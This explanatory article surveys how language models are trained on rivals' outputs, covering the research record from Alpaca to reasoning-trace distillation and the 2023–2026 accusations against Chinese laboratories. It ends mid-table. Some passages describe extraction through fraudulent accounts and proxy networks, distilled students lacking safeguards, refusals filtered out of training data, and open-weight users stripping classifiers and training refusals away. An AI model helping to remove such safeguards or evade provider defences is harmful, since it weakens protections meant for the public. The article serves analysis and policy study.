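# Training Language Models on Rivals' Outputs: Imitation Fine-Tuning and the Distillation Disputes

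## What is imitation fine-tuning, and how is it done?

Imitation fine-tuning is a cheap way to build a language model by training it on text written by another, usually stronger, model. The stronger model is called the teacher and the model being trained is called the student. In the cases that cause disputes, the teacher is a closed commercial model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its owner keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained network, on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that takes customers' questions and returns text. The imitator sends many thousands of questions, stores the answers and trains the student on the pairs. University groups made the method popular in early 2023, when it turned out that a passable chatbot could be built for a few hundred dollars. The companies that sell access generally forbid customers to use it to build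 competing models, and by 2026 accusations that Chinese laboratories were doing so anyway had reached the US government.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Base models can continue almost any document but respond badly to requests. To fix this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token. Paid people used to write those answers, but in imitation fine-tuning another model, called the teacher, writes them.

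### Matching probabilities and copying text

Imitation fine-tuning is usually called distillation, but Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the word for something stricter. They wanted to compress a large network into one small enough to serve many users, and they trained the small network on the large one's full list of probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct label. The full list contains more information because it includes probabilities for the wrong answers. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. To give these small probabilities more influence on training, they divided the network's raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution.

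On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the small network's training data. After one setting was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability the large network gave to 3 when shown other digits.

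This method needs more than the text that a closed API gives customers, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods, Lambert therefore distinguishes the technical meaning of distillation from today's colloquial meaning, training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs.

Mathematically the two are close relatives. Write q for the teacher's probabilities over the next token and p for the student's. When the student trains on a token z that the teacher wrote, its loss is −log p(z), which is large if the student gave that token little chance. The average of this loss over everything the teacher might have written is the cross-entropy:

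H(q, p) = −Σ q(z) log p(z) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The second equality comes from adding and subtracting Σ q(z) log q(z). H(q) is the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is and does not change as the student trains. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, is Σ q(z) log(q(z)/p(z)), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So SFT on sampled text pulls the student, on average, towards the probabilities that the API withholds. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

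If a teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A student that gives each token a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10, so the divergence is 0.30. Perfect training would reduce the loss only to 0.80.

A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can compute all of this at once. A developer who has only text must estimate it, and after 100 draws from the same prompt, the estimate of the 0.7 still has a standard error of about 0.046. Reducing that error tenfold takes 10,000 draws, and in practice nobody draws so often. A long answer also soon reaches a point that occurs nowhere else in the training set, where the data contains a single token instead of the teacher's whole list. The method still works because similar contexts recur and the noise of single draws averages out across them. Training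 on text also allows the teacher and student to split text into different tokens, which Lambert notes is not possible when matching probabilities token by token.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

A developer who imitates a model by copying its text needs a large supply of instructions to give it, and much of the inventive work of 2022 and 2023 went into getting them. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model write them. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. In each round, their program put eight instructions into a prompt, six from the human-written set and two from earlier rounds, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's large base model, wrote similar new ones.

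Next, GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks, it tended to write inputs that all had the same label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. The program therefore had GPT-3 write the label first and then an input to fit it. To keep the collection varied, the program added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. It also discarded duplicates and tasks about images or graphs. The final collection had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, on which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 itself.

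GPT-3 was thus both teacher and student. One author checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The fine-tuned model's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks still rose from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 scored by an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations. Because the examples came from GPT-3 itself, fine-tuning probably taught it the form of an answer rather than new knowledge. Untuned GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point.

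In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with those of a stronger model, InstructGPT-003. The model trained on these answers did 10% better in human ratings. They described this technique as distillation, and three months later it became the main approach.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, gave the same 175 seeds to that stronger model, called text-davinci-003 in OpenAI's API, and had it write both instructions and answers. The Stanford group used the resulting 52,000 pairs to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model that Meta had just released. Generating the pairs cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. The group prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms already barred using its output for competing models.

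Five student authors then compared Alpaca with its teacher on the test requests from Self-Instruct, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the authors, who also warned that the test was small and narrow. With 179 verdicts, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points in either direction. The requests may also have been too easy. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published the same month, reports that good chatbots answer that test set so well that people struggle to tell them apart. Alpaca had learned its teacher's style, including its short answers, but Taori and colleagues found that it often made things up, "even compared to text-davinci-003". For example, it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, which has been Dodoma since 1974.

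### Shared conversations and invented ones

LMSYS, a group of students and professors from Berkeley and several other universities, gathered about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT, instead of querying the API. These conversations improved on Alpaca's data because real users had asked the questions and the exchanges ran over several turns. The group converted the web pages to plain text, removed poor samples, cut long conversations into pieces and fine-tuned LLaMA on them. It computed the loss only on the chatbot's turns so that the model would learn to answer users, not imitate them. Training the version with 13 billion parameters, Vicuna-13B, cost about $300.

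The announcement credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT quality". To get that figure, LMSYS had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, from role play to coding, and selected ten in each. GPT-4 then saw the answers of two models to the same question side by side and scored each out of ten. Adding up the scores over 80 questions gave these totals, out of a possible 800:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as share of opponent |
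|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (no fine-tuning) | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The headline is based on the 92% in the bottom row and Bard's 99%. The 92% is a ratio of scores and does not mean that Vicuna could do nine tenths of what ChatGPT could. By the same calculation, LLaMA with no fine-tuning achieved 74% of Vicuna's quality, so a gap of eight points is considerable. Vicuna's total score also varied by 66 points depending on its opponent. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions. LMSYS was open about much of this. The asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and LMSYS conceded in the post that GPT-4 judged coding and mathematics poorly and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

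In *Koala*, another Berkeley group (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding other data to ChatGPT's text would produce a better student. They trained one student on about 30,000 cleaned ShareGPT dialogues and a public set of questions with both human and ChatGPT answers. For a second student, they added roughly twice as much openly available data. When about 100 crowd workers compared the two, the second student did slightly worse, if there was any difference. The comparison isn't clean, because the "open" data included Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which an OpenAI model had generated. The group concluded that training prompts should resemble what users will really ask. They also suspected that small models pick up a large model's confident style before its accuracy, which Gudibande and others soon tested.

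*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method for making training instructions harder. Because people rarely write hard instructions, the method had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's over four rounds. Each rewrite used one of six prompts, chosen at random. Five made the instruction harder, such as by adding a constraint or more steps of reasoning, usually with a limit of 10 to 20 extra words so that difficulty rose gradually. The sixth produced a new, rarer instruction in the same field. A filter removed failed rewrites, such as those that ChatGPT answered with a short reply containing "sorry". The researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the resulting 250,000 instructions, to match the size of Vicuna's training set. Human judges gave the trained model a win rate 12.4 points above Vicuna's on the researchers' own test, which deliberately included more hard questions, and 3.8 points above it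 on Vicuna's test.

For UltraChat, described in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) generated dialogues with no human user. One copy of ChatGPT played the user and another answered. The simulated user kept slipping into the role of the assistant, so the researchers gave it a personality and reminders of its purpose. They collected about 1.5 million dialogues, covering questions about the world, creative writing and work on existing texts. The dialogues averaged 1,467 tokens, against 91 for an Alpaca example. The student model trained on them scored 9.02 out of 10, only slightly above Vicuna's 8.96, despite having some twenty times as many training conversations. The scores came from ChatGPT, which had also generated the student's training data.

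### The practice in 2026

In 2023, a student model's training after the base model could consist entirely of SFT on a teacher's answers. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the change to 2025, when R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) central to this stage of training. In RL, the model makes its own attempts at a problem and is rewarded for good ones. Models trained this way write out their step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

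Developers now mostly use teacher outputs just before reinforcement learning (RL). According to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, they use them to seed reasoning behaviour, typically with about a million prompts, and then run long RL. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls the outputs cold-start data. RL has nothing to reward until the student gets some problems right, and worked examples bring it to that point sooner. The examples are not essential, since DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 from its base model by RL alone, though this was less efficient and gave somewhat odd results. Both writers build models, and Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils, but they are relying on their judgement as practitioners and do not measure how much the seeding contributes.

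The training data has also changed. Lambert's lecture puts Alpaca at roughly 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, an open reasoning dataset from 2025, at 10 billion. That is about 200 tokens per prompt for Alpaca and 8,000 for OpenThoughts 3. Developers also want examples of agent behaviour, in which a model uses tools and works through a long task on a computer. In February 2026, Interconnects described this as the most distinctive thing other models could learn from Claude, but predicted that Claude's advantage would fade within months.

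A student trained on a teacher's text is prone to compounding errors in long outputs. It learns from the teacher's sentences but in use has to continue its own. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that if the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it drifts ever further from its training data. Lambert cites a result from the study of imitation learning as an analogy, not as a theorem about language models. In that result, accumulated error can grow with the square of the length, but it grows only in proportion to the length if the learner practises on its own attempts and gets corrections. RL provides this kind of practice, which requires the student to generate the attempts itself.

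Inkling, a model with public weights, illustrates the current order of training stages. It was released on 15 July 2026, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Raschka reports that its post-training began with SFT on text from other models with public weights, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the remaining computation then went into RL, with more than 30 million attempts.

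Models with public weights are attractive teachers because closed APIs have stopped returning full reasoning traces. They also make the strict kind of distillation possible again. A newer form of it, on-policy distillation, has the student write the answer and uses the teacher's probabilities to score every token. Lambert finds that the technique thrives mainly within a laboratory's own family of models, since teacher and student must normally share a token vocabulary.

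## How much ability does a student gain from a teacher's outputs?

The preference tests of 2023, including the one behind Vicuna's "90%", did not show whether a student had gained knowledge and skill. Several of the researchers behind Koala then tested for both in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) and found that the students had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT.

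### Style without knowledge

The group used ChatGPT text that was already online: about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord, a messaging service. The student models were GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 or 13 billion. Training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

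About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. Adding training data soon stopped improving the ratings. The test left out coding requests because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

The researchers then ran three benchmarks with known answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia). On all three, students trained on the broad collection of conversations did no better than their base models, and some did worse. Switching to a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT text.

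For Natural Questions, the group also made a targeted training set. They started with ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation data and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the benchmark, and the students scored as follows:

| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
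| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The 13B base model started 11 points behind ChatGPT. Broad imitation widened the gap to 16 points, while targeted imitation narrowed it to 4. For the 7B model, targeted imitation narrowed the gap from 14 points to 9.

These scores partly reflect the form of the answers. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match. The targeted data consisted of answers a few words long, while the conversations taught the student to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch caused the falling scores, so the drop from 20 to 15 need not mean that the student forgot anything. Sample answers in the test prompt would have reduced the problem, but the paper describes the test as three-shot (three samples) in one place and zero-shot (none) in another. The 6,000 targeted examples could not have contained the answers to most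 of the test questions, so the student trained on them more likely learned to recall facts from pre-training.

To measure style, the researchers compared each student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same request. They also compared ChatGPT with itself, using a second answer, which gives a rough upper limit:

| Measure | LLaMA base model | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
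|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student had an authoritative tone after training on only 20 million tokens. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, their best student wrote an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

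Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pre-training, which uses perhaps a thousand times more data than fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning trains the model to use that knowledge. They warn that imitating a teacher with more knowledge can do harm, because training a student to state facts it did not learn in pre-training also trains it to guess.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" also lists reasons to be cautious about its results. ChatGPT may have seen the benchmarks during training, which would exaggerate its lead. The experiments used simple data collection methods and only SFT, although a teacher could also provide feedback for RL. The pessimistic conclusion applies to students much weaker than the teacher. According to the paper, if two companies have equally good base models, one can easily copy the behaviour of the other's model.

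### Explanations and reasoning traces

Within weeks, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) reported better results from a student of the same size in *Orca*. They trained LLaMA 13B on about five million answers from ChatGPT and then one million from GPT-4. They had the teachers explain their answers, for example by telling them to think step by step and justify the result. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca matched ChatGPT and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, but well below GPT-4. Because the researchers both added explanations and used more data, comparing Orca with earlier students doesn't show how much each change contributed. The result also fits one of the Berkeley group's predictions, that broad imitation would need a far larger and more varied dataset.

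In *Orca 2* (2023), Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues tried to teach the student to choose its own method. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for each type of task, such as to work step by step or to answer directly, then removed those instructions from the student's training examples and kept the answers. On reasoning tests, students with 7 and 13 billion parameters matched or beat models five to ten times their size.

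By January 2025, researchers had much stronger students and could train them on long reasoning traces. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 questions from 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety. They collected traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model that displayed its reasoning at the time. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%. It reached 56.7% when the software made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than the 50% score.

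*Sky-T1* (2025), from Berkeley's NovaSky team, used reasoning traces from an open model, although it is sometimes grouped with s1 as a cheap copy of a closed one. The team took 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, whose weights Alibaba had published, and used OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini only to tidy their format. For about $450, they raised the score of the same student that s1 used from 16.7% to 43.3% on the same competition. The two groups' starting scores for that student differ by three problems out of 30, so small differences in these results mean little, but the gains are much larger.

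One reason 1,000 traces did what 150 million tokens of chat could not is that a trace breaks a hard prediction into easy ones. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. If the training answer is just "408", the student has to predict the number in one step, and if it cannot do the calculation internally, it can only memorise the result. A trace might say that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the total is 408. Each step follows from the text before it, and the student can use the same steps on other numbers. The student also spends more computation on each problem, because it writes more tokens before it answers.

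However, the student must already be able to perform the steps. Meta trained LLaMA 13B on about one trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion. A thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics, so s1's traces probably taught Qwen to work for longer with what it already knew. NovaSky got only modest gains from students with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which supports this explanation. The test also matters, because working for longer helps with a competition problem but rarely helps a model recall who sang a particular song. The 2023 and 2025 results therefore conflict less than they seem to, though no single experiment varied the student, data and test separately.

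### Full traces and summaries

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of how much less ability a student model gains when the provider shows only a summary of the teacher's reasoning instead of the full trace.

Anthropic trained students on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, the student trained on full traces solved 80.4% and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. With 500 problems, this 8.6-point gap is about three times the standard error, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it. The teacher solves 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, so training on full traces instead of summaries roughly halved the student's gap to the teacher. 许 does not give the student's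 score before training, so these results show how much full traces add over summaries but not the total gain from distillation.

OpenAI described a similar experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of one student, one on summaries and one on full traces, and then gave both a small amount of RL. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. With the largest allowance for reasoning, about 520,000 tokens, the scores were:

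| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

Full traces helped in all four comparisons. OpenAI concludes that a large number of them can teach a student skills beyond the original tasks, since the teacher had done defensive work and one of the tests measures attack. But the advantage depended on how many tokens the student could use. With only about 16,000 tokens after RL, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

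Both companies sell access to models while hiding the traces, so they have a commercial interest in showing that traces are valuable. But in OpenAI's figures, students also gained without a teacher. RL raised each student's score by 12 to 29 points, more than using full traces instead of summaries did in any of the four comparisons.

### How much of a finished model comes from its teacher?

Lambert agrees that traces matter, writing that a closed model's outputs would be very hard to train on without them. But he thinks distillation contributes a shrinking share of a finished model's ability. Before laboratories expanded RL, SFT supplied most of the improvement over the base model, but now much of the work comes after SFT. He expects a teacher to help most when a developer moves into a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics.

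*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from that later training. The American company Cognition built its coding model SWE-1.7 by applying more RL to Kimi K2.7, a Moonshot model that had already undergone extensive RL. The model's score rose from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode, a test of software engineering, and from 72.7% to 81.5% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. These gains are large for a model that had supposedly been through most of its training, but they don't show how much of Kimi's starting ability came from other companies' models.

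A teacher's outputs could also contribute to RL. Anthropic has accused a Chinese laboratory of having Claude grade answers, which would let Claude's judgements serve as the reward. Lambert thinks there were too few samples to have much effect, and that using the strongest models as graders throughout RL would cost too much. Once a student can solve some problems, its progress usually depends on varied practice tasks and a reliable way to check the results, which a collection of model answers does not provide.

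The strongest teacher also isn't always the best one. Open projects such as OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers, according to Lambert, who helped build Olmo. Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that a student trained on its own outputs did as well on financial reasoning as one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a more advanced Chinese model.

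A laboratory that lost access to Claude or ChatGPT would have alternatives. It could use a teacher with public weights, as Nvidia largely did for its latest Nemotron models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. It could also pay experts to write out their reasoning, as American laboratories already do through companies such as Scale and Mercor, though this is slower and costs more.

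Lambert does see some value in closed teachers. After Anthropic published figures for two Chinese laboratories in February 2026, he estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's SFT data. He judged that so much text could meaningfully improve a model, but did not consider it a crucial factor in the laboratories' results.

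Most of these findings are compatible, since full traces can be much better than summaries even if RL later contributes more than either. The main disagreement is about what Chinese laboratories would lose without closed teachers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says distillation is used extensively to help foreign laboratories keep pace, at a fraction of the usual time and cost. Lambert thinks its effect on the gap between American and Chinese models would be hard to measure. Neither trace experiment settles this, because every student in both learned from a closed teacher. A direct test would add a student taught by an open model or by people and give all the students the same long RL training. OpenAI's small amount of RL narrowed the gap between its two students on one test and widened it on the other, so the effect of longer training is hard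 to guess.

### Do safeguards transfer?

The student models of 2023 learned some of ChatGPT's caution. Gudibande and colleagues tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to lead models into offensive language, and scored the continuations automatically. The more ChatGPT text a student had trained on, the less toxic its continuations were, because the student had learned to decline as ChatGPT did.

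The companies now warn of the opposite. Anthropic writes that distilled models have in practice lacked "proportionally robust safeguards". The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says more cautiously that an imitator can copy a model's core capabilities without necessarily copying its safety measures.

Both can be true, because a student learns the behaviour in its training data. Public ChatGPT conversations covered all kinds of requests and included refusals. An imitator who wants coding ability collects successful coding work, which contains few refusals. The imitator may also delete any refusals that appear, as WizardLM's filter did with short apologies.

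Yu and colleagues found this kind of selective transfer with censorship. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions about other subjects. They trained American models on its financial reasoning, and the students improved at finance but became no more censored. They work for a company that builds such models, and they studied one narrow field, but students trained the same way could also gain ability without picking up a teacher's refusals.

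The two sides are also talking about different safeguards. A student can learn polite language on a toxicity test much more easily than consistent refusal of dangerous requests in biology or cybersecurity, especially when users try to get around the refusal. Providers also run classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers, and they close suspicious accounts. These protections are outside the teacher, so a student cannot learn them from its text. A developer that distils a model can still build its own protections, so weak safeguards in the released model are partly that developer's choice. If the developer publishes the weights, though, anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifiers and train the refusals away.

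## Who has accused whom, and on what evidence?

Most of the accusations are based on contract terms. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's forbid them from using Claude to build a competing product, including by training a competing model, and Google's terms for the Gemini API contain a similar ban. These clauses allow some distillation. For example, a shop can train a spam filter on ChatGPT's answers because the filter doesn't compete with OpenAI the way a company's chatbot would.

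A contract binds only those who accept it. Anyone who opens an account does so, but a person who downloads other people's conversations from ShareGPT, or buys transcripts from a reseller, may never have agreed to anything. Copyright and trade-secret law can apply without a contract, but neither fits well. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so a chatbot's answer may have no copyright, and OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights the company has in it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue over secrets that someone acquired by "improper means", which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. An answer that any customer can buy is hardly a secret, so a provider would have a better case over a hidden reasoning trace that someone obtained under a false identity. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers the trade-secrets act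 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, "likely not enough" against large campaigns with state links.

### Bard, ByteDance and DeepSeek

The first prominent dispute was between two American companies. In March 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that a Google researcher, Jacob Devlin, had resigned after warning that the company was training its chatbot Bard on ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. Google told The Verge that Bard "is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT". According to The Information's source, Google had stopped using the conversations after Devlin's warning. Google's denial was in the present tense, so it does not contradict this account. Even if the report was right, Google could have downloaded the conversations without accepting OpenAI's terms, as the Vicuna group did openly that month.

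The evidence against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was stronger. In December 2023, The Verge reported from internal documents that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API in Project Seed, its effort to develop its own language model. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, but called the company's use of the API "minimal". ByteDance replied that it had used GPT's output to annotate data early in the project and had removed that output from its training data around mid-2023. It also said it had a licence, through Microsoft, to use GPT in products outside China. The two sides therefore agreed that ByteDance had used some GPT output in development, but disagreed about how much and for how long.

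DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its low reported costs alarmed American investors. Within days, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation. Bloomberg reported that, the previous autumn, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, repeated the charge on television that month, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. None of them published the records behind these claims.

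DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper together with the reviewers' questions. The company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning written by OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers generated by those models. The denial about reasoning is plausible, because OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of o1, its reasoning model at the time, and DeepSeek had shown that RL alone could produce much of the behaviour. It doesn't settle whether DeepSeek also trained V3, the model underneath R1, on ordinary ChatGPT answers. V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but it could have learned that from the web.

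### The companies' accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models". This is more specific than the 2025 charge because it concerns DeepSeek's own staff. But every customer of an API writes code to access it, so the accusation depends on whether DeepSeek concealed its access, and OpenAI released no records showing that it did.

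Google reported a campaign against Gemini in the same week. According to Lawfare, another law and policy publication, the campaign involved 100,000 queries. Google did not name a suspect, so its report is evidence that such campaigns happen, but not that any particular company ran one.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories had allegedly broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use, to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed over 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the company at the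 centre of the public argument.

Anthropic attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence", using IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical information sent with each request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic was consistent with its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of that traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

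If Anthropic has described these matches accurately, they are strong evidence that the laboratories used Claude, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post contains no logs or account details, and the only prompt in it is an approximation. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details, since a laboratory that knew which signals identified it could change them. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the accused laboratories and used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

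The totals are also hard to interpret. The laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access, and Anthropic says that one such network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two. A provider also cannot see whether a laboratory trains on an answer, discards it or uses it for ordinary work such as fixing code. Some of the requests are hard to explain as ordinary work. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade responses against set criteria, both of which are useful for training. The purpose of the coding requests, which made up much of the traffic from MiniMax, is less obvious.

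### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported the companies' case in a memorandum accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. He said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios's *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

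The government's most detailed statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

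The agencies inferred this last claim, that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a company could collect that much text even if its models would be almost as good without it. Billions of tokens is also an ordinary size for a fine-tuning set, since OpenThoughts 3 has 10 billion. The agencies may have secret intelligence that supports the claim, but the advisory's section on attribution mainly lists companies, teachers and skills, and doesn't explain how the agencies learned of them.

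The dates raise a further problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the twelve teachers came out after that:

| Teacher listed for R1 and V3 | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 |
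| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
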